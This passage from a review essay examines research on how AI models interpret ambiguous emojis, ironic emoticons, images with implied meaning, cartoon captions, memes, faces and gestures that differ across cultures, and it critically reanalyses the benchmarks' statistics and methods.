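*EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2026) presents a test of 1,000 items, each with a sentence containing an ambiguous emoji, a question about it, and two short contexts that call for different answers. In one item, a woman posts a 💣 after an announcement. The emoji means shocking news if the context says the news was shocking, and a literal bomb if the discussion was about military action. Other items depend on cultural background or social intent, such as whether a gesture signals sincere acceptance or dismissal.

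The pairs make it harder to score well by guessing. The two questions in a pair never share a correct answer, so a reader who ignores the context, and therefore gives the same answer to both, scores at most 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs.

People got both questions right in 88.5% of pairs, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4, the best of nine models. The table shows results for the five strongest or best-known groups of readers and one small open model. The percentages of pairs with one or neither question right are calculated from the published scores, using the fact that accuracy on single questions equals the share of pairs with both right plus half the share with one right.

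| | Both right | One right | Neither right | Both right, social intent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.5% | 4.2% | 7.3% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4 | 58.8% | 32.8% | 8.4% | 54.2% |
| Ernie Bot 4.0 | 52.5% | 38.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 48.0% | 40.4% | 11.6% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.7% | 43.6% | 19.7% | 27.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | 13.5% | 49.4% | 37.1% | 11.9% |

GPT-4 got both questions in a pair wrong about as rarely as people did. Nearly all of its shortfall comes from pairs where it got only one right. In those pairs, it might have used the same interpretation in both contexts, or it might have changed its answer and been wrong for another reason.

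GPT-4 answered 75.2% of single questions correctly. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have answered both questions correctly in 0.752 × 0.752, or about 57%, of pairs. It actually did so slightly more often. A model that often stuck to one interpretation would tend to score lower than 57%, because it would get at least one question wrong in each such pair. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was unusually insensitive to context. However, some pairs were probably harder than others, which could hide a tendency to stick to one interpretation.

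All nine models did worst on social intent, while people did about as well on it as on the rest. A defender of premise 3 would expect this, since these items depend on tone and attitude. But GPT-4 got nearly twice as many of these pairs right as Gemini 2.5, and the lack of a body or a social life can't explain that difference because both models lack them. Whatever does explain it could also account for part of the gap between GPT-4 and people. Even LLaMA-7B, at 11.9%, scored higher than a reader who ignored the context could.

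Some of the models' errors came from favouring one common meaning. For three emojis, Huang and colleagues counted literal and figurative answers to a sample of 82 questions, of which 41 called for a literal answer and 41 for a figurative one. GPT-4 gave 35 literal answers and LLaMA-7B gave 11. Ernie Bot, a Chinese model, leaned towards the literal meaning for the red lantern but gave a figurative answer to 21 of 22 questions about the performing arts emoji. These samples are small, but LLaMA-7B strongly favoured figurative answers, applying a common use it had learned for these emojis even where the context called for another.

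One weakness of the test is that GPT-4 marked all the answers, including its own. This seems to have had little effect on the scores, because people who marked a sample agreed with GPT-4 on 90.5% to 98.5% of answers, depending on the model. In that sample, GPT-4 gave itself a pair score of 59.6%, and the human markers gave it 60.1%.

Two other figures that Huang and colleagues report appear to contradict each other. GPT-4 gave different answers in only 40.6% of pairs, which is less than the share of pairs in which it got both questions right. This should be impossible, because the two questions in a pair have different correct answers. The same contradiction appears for six of the nine models. The two measures may come from different samples or use different standards for what counts as a different answer.

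A more serious possibility is that the marker accepted one vague answer in both contexts. "Something explosive", for example, could be marked correct for both shocking news and a bomb. The pair scores would then be too high, though the agreement with human markers makes this less likely. Until the contradiction is explained, the 40.6% is poor evidence that GPT-4 ignores context.

The selection of items also favoured people. Three reviewers checked each item, and the researchers revised or discarded any whose two contexts didn't lead to clearly different interpretations. People's score of 88.5% therefore applies to emojis in contexts that other people had already found clear, and doesn't measure how often people understand the emojis they receive.

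Huang and colleagues published the test in March 2026, but they ran it on GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They also told the models to answer with a single word or phrase, which left little room for reasoning in the answer. The results support the claim about performance for these models under these conditions, but they can't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

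### Ironic emojis

Irony is the main difficulty in "Sure 🙂". *Irony in Emojis* (Zheng, Lyu and Luo, 2025) compares GPT-4o's judgments of irony with people's. For the human data, five postgraduate students had rated posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, from 1 (not ironic) to 5 (strongly ironic). The researchers then gave each of 82 emojis the average rating of the posts that contained it. The kiss emoji appeared in 27 posts, 23 rated 1, two rated 2 and two rated 3, so its score was 33/27, or 1.22.

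Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4o a picture of each emoji and had it rate how likely it would be to use that emoji to express irony. Converted to the same scale as the human data, its ratings averaged 2.21, compared with 1.73 for people. The two sets of ratings were weakly correlated (0.28). The researchers conclude that GPT-4o rates emojis as more ironic than people do, perhaps because its training data contained too many ironic examples.

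The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because people and the model answered different questions. The students judged how ironic whole posts were, and the irony may have come from the words rather than the emoji. GPT-4o judged whether an emoji on its own would suit an ironic message. An emoji can suit irony well and still appear mostly in sincere posts, since sincere posts are much more common.

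For example, about 11% of the Weibo posts had a rating of 4 or 5. Suppose an emoji appeared in 40% of those posts and 20% of the others. It would be twice as common in ironic posts, so a high rating for irony would be reasonable. But 4.4% of all posts would be ironic and contain the emoji, while 17.8% would contain it without being ironic, so only about 20% of the posts containing it would be ironic. Its average rating would therefore be low, and both the students and GPT-4o could be right.

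Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that language and culture also differed, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o mostly on English text. When they told GPT-4o to imagine being a user of a certain age, its irony ratings fell as the age rose. This fits research they cite showing that younger people are better at detecting irony in emojis. GPT-4o seems to have learned something about how generations differ, though the study didn't test whether it would use this when interpreting a message.

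GPT-4V, an earlier model, had similar problems. A 2024 study by Lyu and others, summarised by Zheng and colleagues, found notable differences between the model's interpretations of emojis and human behaviour. The study's explanations included the subjectivity of the task, cultural bias and too little material from non-English cultures. Neither study can distinguish a failure to understand irony from unfamiliarity with a community's customs.

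### The emojis that models choose

Newer models choose emojis that people find suitable. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 pick one emoji for each of about 100,000 lines of dialogue. Human reviewers checked 1,297 of the choices in context, without knowing which model had made them, and judged 1,293 valid. Only three were clearly unreasonable according to most reviewers.

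This standard is easy to meet because most lines have several suitable emojis and the models received a description of the speaker's situation. Choosing a suitable emoji is also a different task from interpreting someone else's. A person who wants to seem friendly can safely add 🙂 without being able to tell when a colleague's 🙂 expresses resentment.

Jin and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of the three people who picked emojis for 120 lines. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 (no emojis in common) to 1 (the same emojis in the same proportions). The average overlap was 0.45 for individual emojis and 0.67 when the researchers sorted the emojis into nine groups by how the models had used them. People and models therefore often chose different emojis for similar purposes.

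On another measure, the combined choices of four models differed less from people's choices than one person's choice differed from the other two people's. This comparison favours the models, because four combined choices are more likely than a single choice to overlap with people's choices. Still, it gives no reason to think the models' choices were unusual by human standards.

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own test and found that ratings of emoji quality can be misleading. Eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, summed up 17,100 sentences in Bangla, English or Hindi, using at most five emojis per sentence. Three fluent Bangla speakers then rated every model's emojis for 290 of the Bangla sentences.

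The raters' agreement was barely above chance, at 0.014 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences between raters accounted for 22.1% of the variation in scores, while differences between the models that wrote the emojis accounted for 0.7%. Claude 3 Haiku came first when Sadab and Sakhawat left out one rater and last when they left out another. Models that wrote more emojis tended to get higher ratings. When the researchers compared only answers with the same number of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first.

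They calculated that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters for the same sentences, and that no number of extra sentences would make up for having only three raters. With a small group of raters, one model can seem better at emojis than another because of the raters' tastes.

Sadab and Sakhawat therefore tried a test that needs no raters. They trained a simple classifier to identify a sentence's emotion from a model's emojis alone. In Bangla, the classifier scored between 0.56 and 0.66, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights five emotions equally. Always guessing the most common emotion scored 0.09. So the emojis preserved a good deal of information about the sentences' emotions.

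A classifier trained on emojis from one language did much worse on another, losing 0.25 points on average. The models used almost the same set of emojis in every language, so Sadab and Sakhawat conclude that the models used the emojis to mean different things in different languages. That would resemble the cultural differences among people, but the study doesn't show that the models followed each community's customs. Part of the loss may also come from the sentences, which came from different sources and were labelled for emotion under different guidelines.

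### Emoticons that models read as code

Emoticons can cause more serious errors than emojis because programmers use the same characters in commands. Jiang and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, on 3,757 programming requests that ended in an emoticon. On average, 38.6% of responses counted as confused, ranging from 34.2% for Claude to 43.8% for GLM-4.6.

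In one case, a user says that the file draft_notes.txt is no longer needed and ends with "Delete !(^^)!". GLM-4.6 wrote one command to delete the file and another to delete something called !(^^)!. In another case, the user and the model have just checked that nothing depends on a software image, and the user writes, "Now remove !o~0!". Three models tried to remove an image called !o~0!.

More than 90% of the confused responses contained valid code, so a syntax checker would not have caught them. About half of these did something broader than the user wanted or had different side effects, such as deleting extra files. Jiang and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1-mini the tools of a software agent and retested 105 requests that had already confused it. Between 68% and 76% still caused errors, depending on the agent software.

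The average of 38.6% does not apply to ordinary emoticons. The researchers collected about 62,000 emoticons from online forums, kept about 20,500 that contain symbols common in code, and then favoured those that looked most like code. They also had a language model write requests that left out an object or referred to it indirectly, so that the emoticon would appear where a file name or other object belongs. In the second example, "Now remove" is incomplete without an object.

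Jiang and colleagues report no control in which the models received the same requests without the emoticon. They counted a response as confused if its code was invalid or did something different from the reference answer. If a model misunderstood an incomplete request, the error counted even if the model would have made it without the emoticon. Examples such as the extra command to delete !(^^)! show that emoticons cause some errors, but the study can't show what share of the 38.6% they caused.

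For the same reason, the study gives weak evidence about which situations are riskiest. The paper states that file deletion is the most error-prone task and that requests without earlier conversation cause the most confusion. But its percentages appear to be shares of all confused responses, because those for the three levels of context add up to about 100. A category could have a large share just because it contained more requests.

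A lack of feelings probably doesn't explain the errors that emoticons did cause. Someone doesn't have to feel cheerful to recognise (^^) as a face, or to know that it isn't a file name. Seeing the emoticon may help, because the raised eyes are visible on a screen, while a model that reads text receives only the tokens for brackets and carets. Researchers could test this by giving a vision-language model the same request as a screenshot.

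Some of the strings are ambiguous for people too. Unix allows almost any character in a file name, so a careful programmer who received "Now remove !o~0!" might ask what to remove. Only 0.4% of the models' responses included a request for clarification, and 80% of those came from Claude Haiku 4.5. The instructions probably discouraged questions because they called for direct, minimal answers, preferably commands or code.

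Jiang and colleagues also warned the models that the user often used emoticons and told them not to mistake these for code. On a smaller set of 210 requests, the warning lowered Gemini's rate of confusion from 39.1% to 35.2%, but Claude's rose from 40.1% to 42.5% and GLM's from 49.0% to 52.6%. The researchers suggest that the problem may lie deep in how models represent and ground such symbols. A simpler explanation is that many of the requests were unclear even without the emoticon, because they left out details, such as which file the user meant, that a warning about emoticons couldn't supply.

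## What pictures, faces and gestures convey

Most leading models now receive pictures as well as text, so they could in principle see the raised eyes in (^^). If models misread faces and gestures because they learned only from words, training on pictures should fix this. Whether it does depends on the task. The model may have to name the things in a picture, interpret them in context, or work out what the picture's maker wanted to convey.

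Zhang and Niu (2025), in *Let Androids Dream*, discuss a comic about a princess and a frog that requires all of these. Naming means recognising the princess, the frog and a heart symbol. The context is the fairy tale in which a princess's affection turns a frog into a prince. The comic jokes about that expectation to imply that fairy tales don't always come true.

When a model had to answer directly by picking one of six interpretations, it chose "love is not all-powerful", which stays close to the literal scene. When told to reason step by step, the model recalled the relevant fairy tale but concluded that princesses can transform frogs, the belief the comic makes fun of.

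Zhang and Niu then had the model work in separate steps, describing the picture and listing keywords for its emotion, subject area and rhetorical devices before answering. On 50 English pictures, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 44% to 68%, while an ordinary instruction to reason raised it to 50%. When the separate steps also included looking up background, partly on the web, accuracy rose to 74%. On 50 Chinese pictures, the separate steps raised accuracy only from 42% to 44%, and adding the look-up stage raised it to 52%.

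GPT-4o-mini's parameters and the pictures didn't change, so the gain from 44% to 68% came from knowledge already in the model that it didn't use when answering directly. A lack of grounding therefore can't explain the errors that disappeared.

### Pictures with an implied meaning

The largest tests of this kind date from 2024. *II-Bench* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,222 comics, memes, posters and other images with an implied meaning, selected from about 20,000 pictures on illustration websites. *Can MLLMs Understand the Deep Implication Behind Chinese Images?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a Chinese counterpart, CII-Bench, with 698 pictures. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. Zhang and Niu later ran newer models on both tests.

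| | II-Bench (English) | CII-Bench (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Best person | 98.2% | 81.0% |
| Average person | 90.3% | 78.2% |
| Best model reported in 2024 | 80.9% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 81.0% | 64.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored within about 9 points of the average person on the English pictures, but Zhang, Feng and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already done so in 2024. The gap on the Chinese pictures also stayed the same, at about 14 points. The human score on the Chinese test is the average of only three PhD students, who, like the models, found the questions on traditional culture hard.

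Other models from 2026 may have caught up with people. In September 2026, Zhang and Niu tested several on their 100 pictures from the same two collections. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88% on the English ones and 80% on the Chinese ones, and Qwen3.8-max scored 84% and 82%. Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse, at 64% and 54%.

The test used only 50 pictures per language, so a model that scored 88% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 76% to 94%. No people took this smaller test. The researchers also used a third-party service to access the newer models, and GPT-4o scored 52% there on English pictures on which it had earlier scored 74%. The results therefore don't show whether any model matches people, but they rule out a general failure to understand implied meanings in pictures.

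The results by mood give premise 2 some support. On II-Bench pictures with a positive mood, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 80.1% and people averaged 84.7%. On negative pictures, it scored 75.4% and people averaged 92.2%, a gap more than three times as large. This larger gap is better evidence of a weakness with emotion than Liu and colleagues' finding that most models improved when the prompt stated whether a picture was positive, neutral or negative. They concluded from that improvement that the models lacked emotional understanding, but such a hint would help any test-taker because it rules out options with the wrong mood.

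Some low scores look worse than they are. Zhang, Niu and Li (2026), in *MetaphorStar*, turned the II-Bench pictures into true-or-false questions and reported a score of 58% for Gemini 3 Pro, which they called a severe deficiency. That would be barely better than guessing if each statement counted separately, but then it would be very unlikely for one model to score 0% and two to score 20%, as they did.

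The test has 492 statements about 50 pictures, and every reported score is a multiple of 2%, or one picture in 50. A model therefore probably earned credit for a picture only if it judged all ten or so statements about that picture correctly. If Gemini's errors were spread evenly, a score of 58% would mean it judged about 95% of the statements correctly.

### When the words distract from the picture

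Advertisements often make their point through a picture and a slogan together. For *M3R-Bench*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 advertisements and social media posts, about half of which contain a metaphor. One compares a solar farm to a flowing river. The model had to identify whether there was a metaphor, what the metaphor described, what it compared that to, and whether the tone was positive, neutral or negative.

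GPT-5.5 got everything right for only 18.4% of the items. It identified the tone correctly 75.7% of the time, but correctly judged whether there was a metaphor only 59.3% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have scored 51%. In a sample of 100 errors by GPT-4o, the most common type (43%) was relying on the slogan or other promotional language and ignoring the picture. Another 26% mostly replaced the things being compared with broad themes, such as "environmental protection" instead of the solar farm and the river. In 21%, the model failed to recognise a visual technique, such as merging two objects into one.

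The 18.4% can't be compared with human performance, because the study gives no human score for the test. The researchers also chose items on which five leading models, including GPT-5.5, had disagreed. An automatic measure compared the wording of the model's answer with a reference, so a sensible answer in different words could fail. Even so, the error counts show that GPT-4o often relies too much on the words.

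That weakness can lead a model to misread sarcasm. Someone might post a photo of a flooded campsite with the caption "Perfect weather for camping". The words are cheerful, and only the picture shows that they are sarcastic. A model that relied on the caption would get the sender's attitude backwards, even if it could correctly name the tent and the water.

### Cartoons and memes

*The New Yorker* runs a contest in which readers write captions for a cartoon. In 2023, Hessel and colleagues used the contest to test models on matching captions to cartoons, choosing the funnier caption and explaining the joke. The models of the time did worse than people. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, along with 21 ordinary participants and one professional caption writer.

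In one cartoon, a giant amoeba occupies an aeroplane seat while the man next to it complains. The matching caption is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." To choose this caption from five options, a reader has to recognise the amoeba, know that an amoeba is normally a single microscopic cell, and see the joke in applying an airline's seating rules to it.

| | Matching a caption | Choosing the preferred caption |
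|---|---|---|
| Professional caption writer | 100% | 100% |
| 21 non-experts | 53% | 66% |
| o3 | 83% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B after humour training | 69% | 76% |
| Guessing | 20% | 50% |

OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, matched captions much better than the ordinary participants but not as well as the professional. Vural and colleagues suggest that o3 may have been more familiar with the magazine's style, since OpenAI has an agreement to display content from the magazine's publisher. Twenty-one people is also a small group, and regular readers of the magazine might have scored higher.

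Choosing the preferred caption is partly a test of taste, because the correct answer is whichever caption the public rated higher. On a harder set of pairs, in which both captions had ranked fairly well, the professional agreed with the public only 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A low score on those pairs is therefore little evidence of a failure to understand the joke.

The models that Vural and colleagues trained sometimes misidentified what a cartoon showed. One mistook a Viking for the Grim Reaper because his weapon looked like a scythe, so everything it inferred about the joke started from the wrong character. A larger model made this kind of error much less often. A model could also fail to supply context, as when one noticed the wordplay on "plane" in another cartoon but missed the reference to Superman.

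Detecting a joke is much easier for language models than analysing it. In *Humor in Pixels* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.98 out of 1 at judging whether online comics were humorous, but only 0.63 on a harder task about the humour. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same.

Audio and video memes add tone of voice, music and timing. *AVMeme Exam* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,032 well-known clips, each with a multiple-choice question. The question for one clip, the wizard's line "You shall not pass", is how a college student might use it as a joke. A student could say it about a difficult final exam, where "pass" has another meaning.

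Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the 846 questions that remained after the researchers removed those easiest to guess from text. It correctly answered 90% of questions about the words in a clip but only 71% of those about how people use the clip. Letting it think longer did not improve its answers about use when it had both sound and video. It scored 86% on English clips and 56% on Persian ones, a gap that is hard to attribute to the lack of a body.

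For comparison, ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers answered questions about clips that were in their own language or had no words. On clips they already knew, they did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro scored 16 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 846 questions, so it would probably have outscored the typical participant. The model had an advantage because no person has seen every clip, while a model may have learned about most of them from the web. But people also learn memes by seeing them many times, so that advantage doesn't make the model's interpretations less accurate.

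### Whether models use the picture at all

A high score on a picture test means little if the model could have answered without the picture. Researchers check this by asking the same questions with the picture removed. The results vary greatly from test to test.

In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answered 57% to 94% of 960 questions correctly with the picture and 49% to 60% without it. The strongest model therefore gained at least 34 points from having the picture, while the weakest gained at most 8. Removing the picture lowered accuracy much more in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), where six open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with it and only 5% to 9% without it.

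A score without the picture has to be compared with guessing. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave an older open model, LLaVA, 300 yes-or-no questions, half of which had the answer "yes". It scored 94% with the picture and 50% without. It might seem that more than half of the score survived, but LLaVA had simply answered "no" every time. A better measure subtracts the score expected from guessing:

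share that survives = (score without the picture − guessing) / (score with the picture − guessing)

For LLaVA, this is (50 − 50) / (94 − 50), or zero. When researchers blacked out only about half of each picture, LLaVA scored 88% and kept (88 − 50) / (94 − 50), or 86%, of its advantage over guessing. With about three-quarters blacked out, it scored 78% and kept 64%. LLaVA may have filled in the missing parts from what it knew, but many of the objects may also have remained partly visible.

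Combining results from several models can exaggerate how often they can answer without the picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered correctly without the picture on 46% of 4,751 questions. If five models guessed independently, at least one would be right 76% of the time on a question with four options and 97% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The 46% therefore doesn't show that the models knew nearly half the answers.

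The same study also reports a more useful figure, which is how much seeing the picture improved accuracy. The gain ranged from about 1 point on a medical exam to 77 points on questions about scanned documents. Medical exam questions often describe the patient in words, but a model has to see an invoice to read the number on it. So the medical exam is a poor test of whether a model can interpret pictures, even though every question includes one.

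The tests of implied meaning seem to require the pictures. A text-only DeepSeek model scored 27% on CII-Bench without the pictures, about 10 points above guessing. On the meme test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 64% with sound and video and 20% with neither.

These results don't show whether a model used the detail that mattered. It could recognise an office in a photograph and then guess people's mood from what usually happens in offices. Withholding the whole picture would lower its score even if it had ignored a forced smile. A stricter test would change only the smile and check whether the answer changed.

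Researchers can also keep the picture and change the context. *CODIS* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) pairs each picture with two contexts, as Huang and colleagues later did with emojis. A woman photographed running through a station could be late for a train or chasing a thief. A model that ignores the context can't get both right. Most of the newer tests present each picture in only one context, so they don't distinguish a model that uses the context from one that has learned the picture's usual meaning.

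### Faces

Psychologists dispute whether a face on its own reveals an emotion, so photographs of faces may be a less direct test of whether a model can recognise a feeling than they seem. On one view, some expressions signal the same emotions everywhere. Critics reply that people also smile when embarrassed and scowl when concentrating, and that viewers need to know the situation to tell the difference.

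The dispute affects what counts as a correct answer. Suppose ten people and a model all label a photograph of a scowling man "angry", but he was trying to read a distant sign. The model has matched human judgment, but both it and the people are wrong about the man. GPT-4o's ratings of photographs in the study by Ogg and colleagues call for the same caution, because the study measured their agreement with the ratings of human viewers.

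Viewers don't always agree either. Chen and colleagues found that English and Chinese participants often read the same emoji face differently. This shows that even a simple drawing of a face can lack a single human reading for a model to match. It doesn't settle the psychologists' dispute, because emojis follow conventions that living faces may not.

A recorded scene gives the viewer more information than a still face because it includes the person's voice and the surrounding events. On the meme test's questions about emotion, Gemini 3 Pro scored 78% with sound alone and 84% with sound and video. The video probably helped, but the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the interpretation of the person who contributed the clip, so these scores also reflect how viewers interpret a scene. If someone says "sure" on camera with a tight smile, a model could agree with most viewers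 that the person minds, even if the person is happy to help.

### Gestures that change meaning at a border

Gestures such as a thumbs-up or crossed fingers have conventional meanings, which a viewer can't work out from the shape of the hand. Crossed fingers are a wish for good luck in the United States but can be offensive in Vietnam, particularly to women. For *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) asked 268 people around the world about 25 gestures, covering 288 gesture-country pairs.

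They then showed photographs of gestures to models from 2024 and earlier. Some questions mentioned only the American meaning, such as "Can I use this gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam?" When local raters had judged the gesture offensive, GPT-4o approved it 82.8% of the time. The most common error was to assume that the American meaning applied everywhere.

When asked about offensiveness, GPT-4o made the opposite mistake, flagging 87% of the offensive cases but also 58% of the inoffensive ones. The two sets of questions covered different gestures, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that the wording of a question, such as whether it asked about luck or offence, strongly affected the answer.

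The 82.8% figure also depends on how the researchers chose the cases. They asked questions about luck and similar wishes only for countries where the gesture was offensive, so a model that always answered "no" would have made no errors. Phi-3 Vision, a small model, had an error rate of only 12.9%, but the test can't show whether it knew the customs or was reluctant to approve anything.

The human standard is also approximate. The researchers counted a gesture as offensive if three of about five raters found it at least rude, or if one found it hateful. The raters came from the same part of the world as the country in question, but not always from the country itself.

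People who have used gestures all their lives make the same kind of mistake. Yerukola and colleagues mention that Richard Nixon offended people in South America by making the "OK" sign with both hands, and that George H. W. Bush did so in Australia by making a V sign with his palm facing inwards. Both men had greeted many crowds, but they didn't know the local meaning. For conventional gestures, knowing the custom matters more than sensorimotor grounding, as it did for taarof.

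### Looking without taking part

Nixon could at least have learned from the crowd's reaction. A defender of the argument can say that training on pictures leaves out this kind of learning. A child smiles, sees a parent smile back, and learns what a smile does by using it. A model may be trained on photographs of millions of smiles that people exchanged, but no one has responded to a smile of its own. On this view, pictures give a model more data to learn patterns from, but not the interaction that gives those patterns their meaning.

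People clearly learn some things well through interaction. Someone who makes an offensive gesture may get a cold look that no guidebook describes, and can then ask a friend what went wrong. But a lack of interaction is a weaker explanation for models' test scores. None of the models learned to smile as a child does, so the lack of that experience can't explain why their scores differ so widely. Without that experience, o3 still matched captions better than 21 people who had it.

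Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about reference for a different reason. They hold that neither pictures nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. A model that receives pixels might represent only patterns of pixels, unless training selected its internal states for carrying information about the things in the picture. Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't provide grounding if the model only passes instructions to a separate system that moves the arms.

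Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, asked why they considered sight and a body separately, when even the simplest bug has both and gets feedback from its actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that newer systems combine the two, such as the robots that the company Physical Intelligence trains to perceive and act.

Such a robot has a better claim to represent cups than a model that has only seen photographs of them, but it won't necessarily understand people better. Picking up a cup gives no feedback on whether a colleague's smile was sincere or whether crossed fingers are rude in Vietnam. For that, a system would have to interact with people and learn from their reactions, which chatbots already do to a limited extent through human feedback on their replies.

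Understanding a joke that depends on a picture may not always require sight. Kryszak imagines giving a language model only the list of moves from a chess game in which the white pieces end up in the shape of a heart, then asking whether the two players are more likely than others to marry soon. To answer, the model would have to work out the position from the moves, notice the heart, and infer that someone had arranged it on purpose. Kryszak would be impressed by a model that could do this.

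Vural and colleagues ran a less demanding version of such a test. They gave DeepSeek-R1, which can't process pictures, written descriptions of the *New Yorker* cartoons, and it matched 74% of the captions, compared with 53% for the non-experts who saw the drawings. But people wrote those descriptions, so they had already looked at the drawings and chosen which details to mention.
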